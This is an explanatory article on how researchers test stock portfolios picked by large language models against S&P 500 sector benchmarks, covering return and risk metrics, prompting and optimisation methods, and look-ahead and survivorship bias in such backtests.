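# Testing stock portfolios chosen by large language models against sector benchmarks in calm and volatile markets

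## What the test asks and the finance needed to follow it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that is trained on large amounts of text and answers prompts in words. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have asked such models which stocks to buy. Researchers check the answers much as they would check a fund manager's picks. They calculate the stocks' return over a given period and compare it with the return of a benchmark, a portfolio that an investor could have held without picking individual stocks.

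In one version of the test, a model picks 20 stocks from one sector of the US market. Researchers then check whether the picks beat that sector's index on dates the model has not seen, and whether the result changes when markets are under stress. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (Voronina, Romanko and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to twelve models across all eleven sectors of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. It covered a quarter it calls stable (January to March 2025) and one it calls volatile (April to June 2025), and reported frequent wins in the stable quarter and many losses in the volatile one. That pattern could come from the models, the two particular quarters or the way the scores work, and telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of finance.

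The sector test grew out of a simpler one. In *ChatGPT-based Investment Portfolio Selection*, Romanko, Narayan and Kwon (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for portfolios of 15, 30 and 45 stocks from the whole S&P 500. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study is mostly of historical interest. Later work added more models, split the test by sector, and went beyond historical market data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes public arenas where LLM agents trade with real or simulated money.

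### Sectors and their indexes

The sector boundaries come from the Global Industry Classification Standard, which the index providers S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI developed in 1999. It assigns each company to one of eleven sectors based on its main business. Energy, Utilities, Materials, Industrials, Financials, Real Estate, Health Care and Information Technology are self-explanatory. Consumer Discretionary covers what people put off buying in a recession, such as cars and hotel stays, while Consumer Staples covers the food and household goods they buy anyway. Communication Services includes telephone, media and games companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) and MSCI have announced revisions for 2028, so anyone running a test across that date will have to state which version they use.

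A sector index holds all the S&P 500 companies in one sector, and some sectors have many more companies than others. Voronina and colleagues counted 23 companies in Energy and 78 in Industrials, so a 20-stock portfolio includes nearly all of the Energy companies but only about a quarter of the Industrials.

An index also needs weights, the share of the money that goes into each company. Most of S&P Dow Jones Indices' stock indexes are cap-weighted. According to its *Index Mathematics Methodology*, each company's weight is proportional to its float-adjusted market value, roughly the share price times the number of shares open to public trading. An equal-weighted index puts the same amount into every company. The *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* lists equal-weighted sector indexes with the same members as the cap-weighted ones, so any difference between their returns comes from the weights alone.

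### A worked example with three stocks

Suppose a sector has only three companies, A, B and C, and a model divides a portfolio among all of them. In a real test, the model also leaves companies out, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Company | Market value, billions of dollars | Weight in cap-weighted index | Weight chosen by model | Return, period 1 | Return, period 2 |
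|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 20% | +12% | −3% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30% | +2% | +2% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 50% | +22% | −8% |

With $M_i$ for the market value of company $i$ and $n$ for the number of companies, the cap weight is $w_i = M_i / \sum_j M_j$ and the equal weight is $w_i = 1/n$. The return of any portfolio or index is the weighted sum of the returns $r_i$ of its stocks:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

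The model's portfolio returns 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 22 = 14% in period 1. The example resets all weights at the start of period 2 to keep the numbers round; in a real cap-weighted index, the weights drift with prices.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Mean | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's portfolio | +14% | −4% | 5% | 9% |
| Cap-weighted index | +10% | −2% | 4% | 6% |
| Equal-weighted index | +12% | −3% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

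The excess return is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's over the same dates, $R_p - R_b$. Against the cap-weighted index, it is +4 points in period 1 and −2 in period 2, or +1 on average. Against the equal-weighted index, the same picks have an average excess return of only half a point. Compounding the two periods gives a cumulative return of 9.4% for the portfolio (1.14 × 0.96 = 1.094) and 7.8% for the cap-weighted index.

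On returns alone, then, the model has won. But its portfolio also swung more widely. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over the $T$ periods, where $\bar R$ is their mean:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R_t - \bar R)^2}$$

(Many studies divide by $T-1$ instead, which makes a large difference over two periods but little over a few dozen.) The model's portfolio has a volatility of 9% and the index has a volatility of 6%, so the portfolio's relative volatility, $\sigma_p / \sigma_b$, is 1.5.

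William Sharpe introduced the usual way of combining return and volatility in 1966. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the risk-free rate $r_f$, which is what a safe holding such as a short-term government bill would have paid, divided by volatility:

$$S = \frac{\bar R - r_f}{\sigma}$$

With a risk-free rate of 0.5% per period, the model's portfolio scores (5 − 0.5)/9 = 0.50 and the cap-weighted index scores (4 − 0.5)/6 = 0.58. The index now ranks higher because the portfolio, despite its larger return, earned less for each unit of risk.

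The Sharpe ratio can mislead in a falling market because higher volatility improves a negative ratio. If two portfolios both average 2% below the risk-free rate, with volatilities of 4% and 8%, their ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, so the more volatile one looks better. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls negative Sharpe ratios uninformative in such cases and notes that the ratio penalises large gains and large losses equally.

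Tracking error measures how far a portfolio strays from its benchmark. It is the standard deviation of the excess return:

$$TE = \sigma(R_p - R_b)$$

In the example, the excess returns of +4% and −2% are each three percentage points from their mean of 1%, so the tracking error is 3%. A portfolio that copied the index would have a tracking error of zero. The information ratio is the mean excess return divided by the tracking error, which here is 1/3. It is the usual score for a manager whose job is to beat an index. Kidd warns that the ratio does not show whether the returns came from skill or luck, or whether they came from many small wins or one large one.

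That leaves beta and alpha. Beta is how much a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by one percent, and alpha is what remains of the return once that exposure is paid for. With the sector index standing in for the market:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_p, R_b)}{\mathrm{Var}(R_b)}, \qquad \alpha = (\bar R_p - r_f) - \beta(\bar R_b - r_f)$$

The index's return differed by 12 percentage points between the two periods and the portfolio's by 18, so beta is 18 / 12 = 1.5. Alpha is 4.5 − 1.5 × 3.5 = −0.75% per period. An investor could have borrowed an amount equal to half their own money at 0.5%, put everything into the index, and earned 14.75% and −3.25%. That would have beaten the model's portfolio by 0.75 points in each period without any stock-picking.

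A portfolio can beat its index on return and still have negative alpha. If its beta is above one, it will tend to beat the index when the index rises and trail it when the index falls, even if the quality of the picks never changes. A model that beats the index in a calm, rising quarter and trails it in a sell-off may therefore have simply picked stocks that move more than the index.

Studies often subtract the effect of style factors as well as that of the market. A style factor is a trait shared by many stocks, such as small size or strong recent price gains, that moves their returns together. If a model picks mostly recent winners, and recent winners did well as a group, an alpha calculation that includes the recent-gains factor doesn't credit the model for the group's performance.

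### Two meanings of dispersion

Return dispersion is the spread of individual stocks' returns around their average over one period. In the example, the three returns in period 1 were 12%, 2% and 22%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. In period 2 they were −3%, 2% and −8%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Unlike volatility, which measures how much one portfolio's returns vary over time, return dispersion compares many stocks over the same period. A white paper using Morningstar data tracks return dispersion in the US market from 2002 to 2025, based on returns over 63 trading days, or about one quarter.

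Return dispersion, the spread of returns among stocks, limits how far a stock-picker's results can differ from the index. If every stock in a sector returned the same, no selection could beat the index or lose to it. The invented sector happened to have more dispersion while it was rising, but dispersion often jumps in turbulent markets, as Indexology Blog's *Introducing the S&P 500 Realized Dispersion Indices* (2025) notes for the S&P 500. A volatile quarter can therefore widen the gap between good and bad picks.

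Dispersion of results across sectors is how much a model's performance against the index varies from sector to sector. It is higher for a model that beats the index by two points in Energy and trails it by two in Utilities than for one that beats it by half a point in both. It can be large when return dispersion is small, and vice versa.

### What the model can know, and when

An LLM has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is said to end. GPT-4's was September 2021, so it kept giving Romanko and colleagues the ticker FB for Facebook's parent company, and they had to change it by hand to the new ticker, META. Ren and colleagues note that the stated cutoff is not always the true one. If a model's training data covers the test period, its score suffers from look-ahead bias, meaning that information unavailable on the decision date has inflated it.

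Researchers therefore divide the data into in-sample and out-of-sample windows. They use the in-sample window to build the portfolio and the out-of-sample window to score it. Ideally, the out-of-sample data was not available to the model. Voronina and colleagues used the five years before January 2025 as in-sample data and the next two quarters as separate out-of-sample windows. They chose two quarters to cover two regimes, which are periods with a distinct market character, such as a calm rise or a crash. Researchers usually label a regime afterwards, once they can see how the market behaved.

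In a backtest, the researcher asks the model for a portfolio today and scores it on past dates. A forward test records the picks before the outcome exists, so information about the outcome cannot leak into them. The researcher then has to wait for the test period to end before scoring the portfolio.

Romanko and colleagues sent GPT-4 each request 30 times, kept the stocks that came up most often, and then asked it for portfolio weights. They scored the portfolios over three windows, starting at GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, at its release in March 2023, and in May 2023. Only the May window comes close to a forward test, because it starts when they collected the picks.

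| Window | GPT-4, 15 stocks | GPT-4, 30 stocks | GPT-4, 45 stocks | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to July 2023 | +13.0% | +11.0% | +10.5% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| 14 March to July 2023 | +30.8% | +24.8% | +21.6% | +18.8% | +28.0% |
| May to July 2023 | +16.9% | +12.9% | +11.1% | +9.9% | +17.1% |

GPT-4's portfolios beat the S&P 500 in every row. Romanko and colleagues also used a standard optimiser to choose 15, 30 or 45 stocks from 485 members of the index, based on five years of earlier prices. Those portfolios generally did worse than GPT-4's. When they kept GPT-4's stocks but used the optimiser to weight them for the highest expected return, the 15-stock portfolio gained 19.8% over the longest window, but at its worst it was 37.5% below its previous peak. They concluded that GPT-4 was good at choosing stocks and less good at weighting them.

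The three rows are weaker evidence than they look. All the windows end on the same day, so the strong market of May to July 2023 counts three times. The 15-stock portfolio also had 42% of its money in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. From May 2023 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, did slightly better than GPT-4's best portfolio, which suggests that much of the gain in those months came from owning big technology stocks. Owning those stocks cannot fully explain the results over the longest window, when the Nasdaq lost money and the GPT-4 portfolios did not.

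A sector benchmark removes part of this ambiguity. When the portfolio and the index both contain only technology companies, the portfolio can't beat the index just by favouring technology, but it can still do so by favouring the largest or most talked-about companies in the sector.

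## How a model is prompted to build a sector portfolio

In their sector study, Voronina and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies: OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4), xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini), DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave every model the same four prompts for each of the eleven sectors.

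The first prompt asks for a "theoretical fund" of at least 20 stocks from the sector, using "investing principles taken from leading funds", with the goal of beating the sector's index. Romanko and colleagues had already used almost the same wording for the whole S&P 500. The word "theoretical" is probably there because models sometimes decline to give investment advice. A second prompt asks the model to reduce its answer to a plain list of tickers.

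LLMs give different answers to the same question, so Voronina and colleagues ran these two prompts ten times per sector. They removed every stock that was not in the sector index. They also removed stocks without a full price history on Yahoo Finance, which excluded recently listed companies. Of the remaining stocks, they kept the 20 that came up most often.

In the third prompt, the researchers gave the model those 20 tickers and asked how it might weight them to beat the index, and why. The fourth prompt turned the reply into a list of numbers. They ran this pair of prompts five times and averaged the weights. Including the first two prompts, each pairing of a model with a sector took 30 requests, so the 132 pairings (12 models × 11 sectors) took about 4,000.

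Voting and averaging make the result less random than a single answer, but they can't remove a preference shared by all ten answers. Romanko and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 tends to pick stocks mentioned often and positively in its training text. If so, keeping the most-named stocks makes the list closer to a popularity ranking. Edwards, in *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?*, gave GPT-4o a hundred investor personas, from value investors to contrarians. Each persona picked 50 US stocks, and the 50 most-named stocks formed the portfolio. The personas have different investment philosophies, but they all draw on the same model's training.

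### Names from the wrong sector

S&P Dow Jones Indices doesn't publish membership lists for its sector indexes, so Voronina and colleagues rebuilt them from Wikipedia's list of S&P 500 companies and checked the number of companies against the official counts. The models named many companies that weren't on these lists. Across ten answers, Claude Opus 4 named 84 different candidates for Energy, and 64 of them were outside the index. This count gives a company named once the same weight as one named every time, so a typical single answer probably had a smaller share of wrong names.

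The table gives six of the eleven sectors. The last column is an average over the twelve models.

| Sector | Companies in index | Valid names per model | Wrong names per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 23 | 20–21 | 15.8 |
| Communication Services | 23 | 20–23 | 15.3 |
| Utilities | 31 | 26–31 | 4.5 |
| Consumer Staples | 38 | 28–35 | 2.0 |
| Information Technology | 69 | 27–49 | 11.5 |
| Industrials | 78 | 32–51 | 4.2 |

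The request causes some of the errors, because a model that has to name at least 20 stocks from a sector of 23 easily includes companies from outside it. Sector size can't explain all of the errors, because the portfolios for Information Technology, which has 69 companies, also included many wrong names. Unclear sector boundaries may have contributed there. People call Alphabet and Amazon technology companies, but the official classification puts Alphabet in Communication Services and Amazon in Consumer Discretionary.

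None of the wrong names reached a portfolio, but the table shows that some portfolios involved little choice. In Energy, every model had 20 or 21 valid names, so the vote could drop at most one stock. Any two models' Energy portfolios must have shared at least 17 of their 20 stocks. Beating the Energy index therefore depended far more on the weights than on the picks. The picks mattered much more in Industrials, where the vote cut each model's list of 32 to 51 companies to 20.

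### Five portfolios from each list

Each list of 20 stocks produced five portfolios. The model-weighted portfolio uses the averaged weights from the third prompt, and the equal-weighted one puts 5% in each stock. The other three come from mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. This method needs an expected return for each stock, collected in a vector $\mu$, and a covariance matrix $Q$, which records how much each stock varies and how closely each pair moves together. It then looks for the weights $w$ that solve

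$$\min_w \; w^T Q w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu^T w \ge \varepsilon, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad l \le w_i \le u$$

The expression $w^T Q w$ is the variance of the portfolio, the square of its volatility. So the method finds the least volatile portfolio whose expected return is at least $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ step by step gives a series of portfolios called the efficient frontier. The frontier runs from the minimum variance portfolio to the maximum return portfolio, and the maximum Sharpe ratio portfolio lies somewhere along it. Voronina and colleagues estimated $\mu$ and $Q$ from their five years of in-sample prices.

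The bounds $l$ and $u$ are half and twice the equal weight, which for 20 stocks means 2.5% and 10%. They keep every stock in the portfolio and stop the optimiser from putting everything into one or two. They also make the maximum return portfolio simple enough to work out by hand. Giving all 20 stocks the 2.5% minimum uses half the money. The other half is enough to raise the six stocks with the highest past returns to 10%, at 7.5 points each, and the next stock to 7.5% with the 5 points left. The remaining thirteen stay at 2.5%. Compared with equal weighting, this shifts 32.5% of the money, the most that the bounds allow.

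The study built five portfolios from each of the 132 lists, 660 in total. The five from each list hold the same stocks, and different models' lists for the same sector overlap heavily, so the portfolios are far from 660 independent tests.

### The models' reasons and the stability of their weights

Voronina and colleagues used the third prompt to get each model's reasons for its weights, then sorted the explanations by type. All twelve models' explanations included choosing high-quality market leaders, looking for growth and managing risk. All twelve models also spread money across sub-sectors, held some defensive stocks and gave less to weak companies. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the first prompt had requested the principles of leading funds, and most funds advertise these principles.

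The models differed more in the details. GPT-4.1 and Gemini described a stable core of holdings surrounded by smaller, riskier positions. Only Claude Sonnet 4 looked for growth at a reasonable price. The paper's classification of strategies is rough, however. Its text names Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples of models that concentrated on top performers, but its table marks five other models for that strategy.

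The three models that the paper calls reasoning-optimised (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini) gave more quantitative explanations, which described scoring stocks on recent price gains, earnings revisions, revenue growth and value, then deriving weights from the scores. The prompt contained none of those figures, so the models must have either drawn outdated ones from training or made them up. The explanations show how a model justifies a portfolio, but they are poor evidence of how it chose the stocks and weights.

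These three models also gave the least stable weights. Averaged over the sectors, the standard deviation of a stock's weight across the five answers was 1.24 percentage points for Grok 3 Mini, 1.14 for o4-mini and 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.42 for Grok 3. The average weight was 5%, so Grok 3 Mini's typical deviation was about a quarter of the average weight. Averaging five answers divides the random variation by $\sqrt{5}$, which reduces Grok 3 Mini's 1.24 points to about 0.55.

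Voronina and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may explain the difference. The evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4, which they did not put in the reasoning group, was nearly as unstable as DeepSeek-R1 at 0.88, and GPT-5, which can also reason before it answers, was at 0.62.

### What the prompt leaves out

None of the four prompts contains a share price, a news story or a company's accounts. They also don't state the date, which quarter the portfolio is for, or even that it will be held for a quarter. They set no limit on risk. The model has only the name of the sector and what it learned in training.

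The model also had no chance to revise its portfolio, so the stocks and target weights stayed the same for both quarters of 2025. The models were not asked to adapt to a change of regime, although Voronina and colleagues suggest that the weaker results in the second quarter show them struggling to do so. A human fund manager who had to submit one portfolio and could not revise it would have had the same difficulty.

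*PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) instead tests models as agents that trade repeatedly. Ten models manage a mix of shares, bonds, commodities, cryptocurrencies, real estate and cash. At each decision, the model receives a snapshot of market data up to that date. It assesses the state of the market, uses that assessment to produce signals for each asset, and sets the portfolio weights. A simulator then executes the trades, deducts trading costs and carries the resulting portfolio forward to the next decision. The models made decisions monthly in 2024 and weekly in three historical periods of market stress.

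Even with fresh data, the ten models in *PortBench* had trouble weighting stocks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.74 to 0.81 for reading the market in 2024 but only 0.26 to 0.31 for their weights. Half of the weight score measures closeness to a reference portfolio computed from recent prices, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that reference. In a separate set of written questions, the models averaged 0.86 on allocation problems that supplied the covariance figures, but none scored above 0.52 on predicting returns. They were much better at applying a formula to supplied numbers than at forecasting. The sector study's prompts supplied no numbers, so its models had to weight stocks without the kind of information that helped most in *PortBench*.

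### What optimisation added, and why five years of prices can mislead

Romanko and colleagues concluded that models are better at picking stocks than at weighting them. If so, having an optimiser set the weights should help. The abstract of the sector study reports that this improved both performance and consistency, but the results section reports that optimisation improved returns in some cases and did not guarantee beating the index.

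For each list of stocks, Voronina and colleagues recorded whether the model-weighted portfolio beat the index and, if it did not, whether any of the other four portfolios did. In both quarters, for some lists, none of the five portfolios beat the index, so the optimiser could not always make up for a poor selection. The cases where one of the other four did win are hard to interpret, because the winner may have been the equal-weighted portfolio, which involves no optimisation, and because four portfolios have a better chance than one of beating an index.

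Another, more general reason to expect little from the optimiser is that its expected returns are very rough guesses. For a stock with a volatility of 30% a year, the average annual return estimated from five years of data has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{5}$, or about 13 percentage points. Using weekly instead of annual prices barely helps, because the average growth over five years depends only on the first and last prices.

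Suppose that 20 such stocks have the same true expected return and that their estimation errors are independent. The highest estimate will then exceed the true expected return by about 25 percentage points a year on average. Stocks in the same sector tend to rise and fall together, so the differences between them are smaller than in this example. The maximum return portfolio will still put most of its money in the stocks whose past returns most overstate their expected returns. This is usually called the error maximisation problem, a name that *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) traces to a 1989 paper by Michaud.

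Overcoming the problem takes far more data than the sector study had. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimisation methods with equal weighting on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better. They calculated that with 25 assets, an optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting. The sector study had 60 months for 20 stocks. Its tight bounds limit the damage, since at least two-thirds of the money stays where equal weighting would put it.

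The minimum variance portfolio is less exposed to estimation error because it uses only the covariance matrix. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) notes that strategies of this kind avoid estimating expected returns. Sampling prices more often also improves estimates of variance but hardly improves estimates of average returns.

The earlier GPT-4 study gives an example of error maximisation, where a wider choice of stocks gave the optimiser more errors to pick from. The portfolios it chose from all 485 stocks looked better on past data than those restricted to GPT-4's 15. But over the longest test window, the 15-stock maximum return portfolio chosen from all 485 lost 7.4%, while the one restricted to GPT-4's stocks gained the 19.8% mentioned earlier.

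Even for stocks GPT-4 had chosen, the benefit of optimising depended on how many stocks were on the list. With 45 stocks over the same period, the maximum return portfolio gained 9.2%, less than equal weighting (9.7%) or GPT-4's own weights (10.5%).

### Asking the model for forecasts instead of weights

Since expected returns are the weak input, another approach is to ask the language model for them and use a formula to set the weights. The usual formula is the Black-Litterman model, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed around 1990. It starts from the expected returns that would make the cap-weighted market the best portfolio to hold. It then moves them towards an investor's forecasts, called views, by an amount that depends on the investor's confidence. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) notes that the method doesn't explain where the views should come from, and that people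 usually supply them by judgement.

*Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took its views from four small language models. Every two weeks from June 2024 to February 2025, each model received the date, a stock's daily returns over the previous two weeks, and the company's name and industry. It then predicted the stock's average daily return over the next two weeks. The researchers asked ten times per stock, using the mean of the answers as the view and their variance as its uncertainty.

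For a single stock considered alone, the combined forecast is a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\pi/(\tau\sigma^2) + q/\omega}{1/(\tau\sigma^2) + 1/\omega}$$

Here $\pi$ is the return implied by the market, $q$ is the model's view, $\omega$ is the variance of its ten answers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the stock's returns and $\tau$ is a constant, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.025. Suppose the market implies 0.04% a day and the model predicts 0.20%. If $\omega$ equals $\tau\sigma^2$, the combined forecast is halfway between them, at 0.12%. If the model's answers vary more and $\omega$ is three times as large, the forecast falls to 0.08%. The full version does this for all the stocks at once and accounts for how they move together.

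The resulting forecasts then went into a mean-variance optimiser, with these results:

| Portfolio | Annualised return | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 11.6% | 0.72 | 8.5% |
| Equal weights | 36.0% | 2.51 | 5.2% |
| Mean-variance, past returns | −1.9% | 0.01 | 18.3% |
| Black-Litterman, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 2.18 | 12.5% |
| Black-Litterman, Qwen 2 7B | 14.9% | 0.60 | 15.1% |
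| Black-Litterman, GPT-4o mini | −12.8% | −0.51 | 11.6% |
| Black-Litterman, Gemma 7B | −25.9% | −1.48 | 21.2% |

The Llama portfolio earned the most, and Lee and colleagues read the results as evidence that model views can substantially improve performance. But equal weighting had the best Sharpe ratio and the smallest fall, and it returned more than the other three models' portfolios. Equal weighting's lead over the S&P 500 is suspect. The researchers used the 50 largest companies in the index as of 26 March 2025, after the test had ended, and companies that have recently risen are more likely to be on such a list. Comparing the portfolios with each other is fairer, since all were built from the same 50 stocks.

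The spread between the models also raises doubts about the measure of confidence, because a model can give ten similar answers that are all wrong. There was also no upper limit on the weight of any one stock, so a few extreme forecasts could dominate a portfolio. Lee and colleagues observed this with Llama, whose views often led to large positions in a few stocks. Over eight months, it is hard to tell skill from a few lucky bets.

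The team's revised version, *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), again reports that the best models beat the traditional portfolios. It attributes most of the performance to each model's consistent investment style, whose success depends on the market regime. If so, choosing a model is more like choosing a type of fund than finding the best forecaster.

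Black-Litterman also needs good estimates. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, notes that the inputs to Black-Litterman and mean-variance optimisation can drift quickly. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) compared six weighting methods, including these two, using the same forecasts of return and risk. Language models scored news about small US companies, and a separate neural network turned the scores and market data into the forecasts.

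The paper lists the nine best results for 2025, one for each combination of three stock filters and three levels of trading costs. Six used a form of risk parity, which spreads risk evenly across the holdings, three used mean-variance optimisation, and none used Black-Litterman. These nine were selected from a very large number of combinations tested on a single year, so luck probably played a part, and Kargarzadeh and colleagues call for a longer test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Risk parity doesn't use return forecasts, so in those six results the news scores could influence the weights only through the network's estimates of risk.

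## Keeping knowledge of the future out of the test

A portfolio's score on past dates means little if knowledge of those dates helped to build it, whatever method sets the weights. This can happen if the model learned about the test period in training, if researchers show it news at a simulated date before the news was published, or if they choose the eligible stocks after the test period has ended. The sector study's prompts contained no news, so only the training data and the choice of stocks matter there. News timing matters for trading agents that read headlines before each decision.

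### What models remember about past prices

Training text about an event usually includes articles written afterwards, so a model learns the event and its outcome together. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak, the photography company. On 28 July 2020 it announced a US government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the jump, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If this model is given the loan announcement in a backtest and forecasts the rise correctly, it may not have used the announcement at all.

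*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured memory across many stocks by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without supplying any data. The rank correlation between the guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the guesses put the moves in exactly the right order. The model guessed the direction correctly 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after the model's training cutoff in February 2026, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. The interval includes zero but is too wide to rule out some real knowledge.

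The same questions about 2022 gave correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. All three models have training cutoffs after 2022. A model may therefore remember a test period that overlaps with its training data, but the overlap doesn't show how much it retained.

Wang also tested whether the memory affects the model's forecasts, by giving GPT-5.6 Luna market data and asking for a forecast of the next 20 days, once with the real names and once without. The forecasts were slightly worse with the names, though they should have been better if memory had helped. The chance that the model rated a randomly chosen stock that rose above a randomly chosen one that fell dropped by about five percentage points. When models traded with real names, they mostly just held more stock.

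### Testing whether memory affects a forecast

Gao and colleagues found a case where memory does seem to matter. They first asked Llama 3.3 70B the Kodak type of question for thousands of company-date pairs and allowed the answer "unknown". Their recall score $L$ is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down", so it is near one when the model picks a direction and near zero when it answers "unknown".

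They then showed the model news headlines from before its cutoff and had it rate each one as good, neutral or bad for the stock. Leaving out some controls, they fitted the next day's return $r$ to the rating $f$ and the recall score:

$$r = a + b_1 f + b_2 L + b_3 (f \times L) + e$$

If $b_3$ is positive, the ratings predict returns better for the company-date pairs that the model recalls best, which suggests that memory contributes to the ratings. In a regression without the recall score, a one-step higher rating, such as good instead of neutral, went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. With the recall score included, an increase of one standard deviation in recall added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, about a third of its size. In a second test, which used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

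Another possible explanation is that widely reported events are both easier to remember and easier to judge. Gao and colleagues point out that the extra effect disappeared in 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff. This supports their case less than it might, because recall also fell to almost zero that year, and with so little variation in $L$ the regression would have had trouble detecting any effect.

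The two studies used different models and tasks. Later articles about a headline often report the next day's price move, while few articles describe how a stock did over an arbitrary 20-day window, so memory may help more with the headline task. Gao and colleagues describe look-ahead bias as specific to the task, the model and the prompt, so finding no bias on one task doesn't rule it out for the same model on another. Their method detects the bias but can't show what the forecasts would have been without the memory. It also needs the probabilities the model assigned to its first word, which some commercial services don't provide.

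### News with the wrong time

US stock exchanges normally close at 16:00 New York time, and many companies publish their earnings shortly afterwards. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports strong earnings at 16:05, and the next day the stock opens at $104 and closes at $103.50. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by calendar date pairs the 16:05 headline with the 16:00 close, so it records a purchase at $100 and a gain of 3.5%. A real trader who read the headline could not have bought in regular trading until the next day's open, at $104, and would have lost about 0.5% by that day's close.

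Wang measured the effect using headlines from 2026. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline reported that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and to sell it short (which profits if the price falls) after a headline reported a miss or a cut.

| How the backtest treats headlines | Trades | Average per trade | Headlines published after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
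| Joined by calendar date, traded from close to close | 444 | +32.0 basis points | +103.0 basis points |
| Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The whole profit came from 178 headlines published after the close. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first row lost about 16 basis points on average.

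The rows differ in when the headline becomes visible and in the price at which the rule trades. Wang tested these two differences separately with LLM agents. Some agents saw the evening's headlines before deciding but still had to buy at the next morning's open. They did no better than agents without the early news, because the opening price already reflected it. Seeing a headline early therefore helps mainly when the backtest also allows a purchase at the price from before the news.

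Smaller mistakes can also leak information from the future. A backtest may read New York timestamps as if they were in another time zone, or use a company's quarterly accounts from the last day of the quarter, although the company published them weeks later. To catch such errors, Wang makes copies of the market data in which everything after a chosen day is random, then replays the model's recorded orders on them. If what the agent sees up to that day changes, information from the future has reached the prompt.

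Whether the check finds a leak can depend on which days it tests. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of twelve recorded runs, 48 in all. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in the 2026 runs none of the check's fixed days was a decision day. In those runs, the check missed every leak that lasted a single day, including one that put the next day's return straight into the prompt. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 leaks.

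### Stock lists drawn up afterwards

Companies that grow can join an index, and those that shrink, fail or are taken over leave it. A researcher who applies today's member list to an earlier year therefore introduces survivorship bias, by including companies because of what happened after that year began and leaving out many that did badly.

Wang used a list of 56 of today's largest US companies in all three test periods. The table compares holding them in equal amounts with holding a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

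| Period | 56 large companies | S&P 500 fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | +22.9 points |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | +6.2 points |
| January to November 2026 | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 points |

In 2020, an investor with the list could have beaten the fund by almost 23 points without choosing among its stocks. The advantage shrinks as the test period gets closer to the date of the list, as expected from survivorship. Equal weighting and conditions specific to each year also affect the differences, so survivorship may not explain all 23 points.

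Requiring every stock to have a complete price history has a similar effect. It removes companies that went bankrupt or left the exchange during the period. It can also remove good investments, since a company bought out at a generous price disappears from the price data too. The bias usually favours the portfolio, but it may not in every sample.

A test can avoid survivorship bias by using a list of the companies that were in the index on the decision date, with prices for those that later disappeared. If that isn't available, comparing portfolios drawn from the same list of surviving companies is still fairly safe, because they all benefit from leaving out companies that did badly and dropped out. Comparing them with the real index would favor the portfolios, because the index held those companies until they left.

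### Testing only after the cutoff

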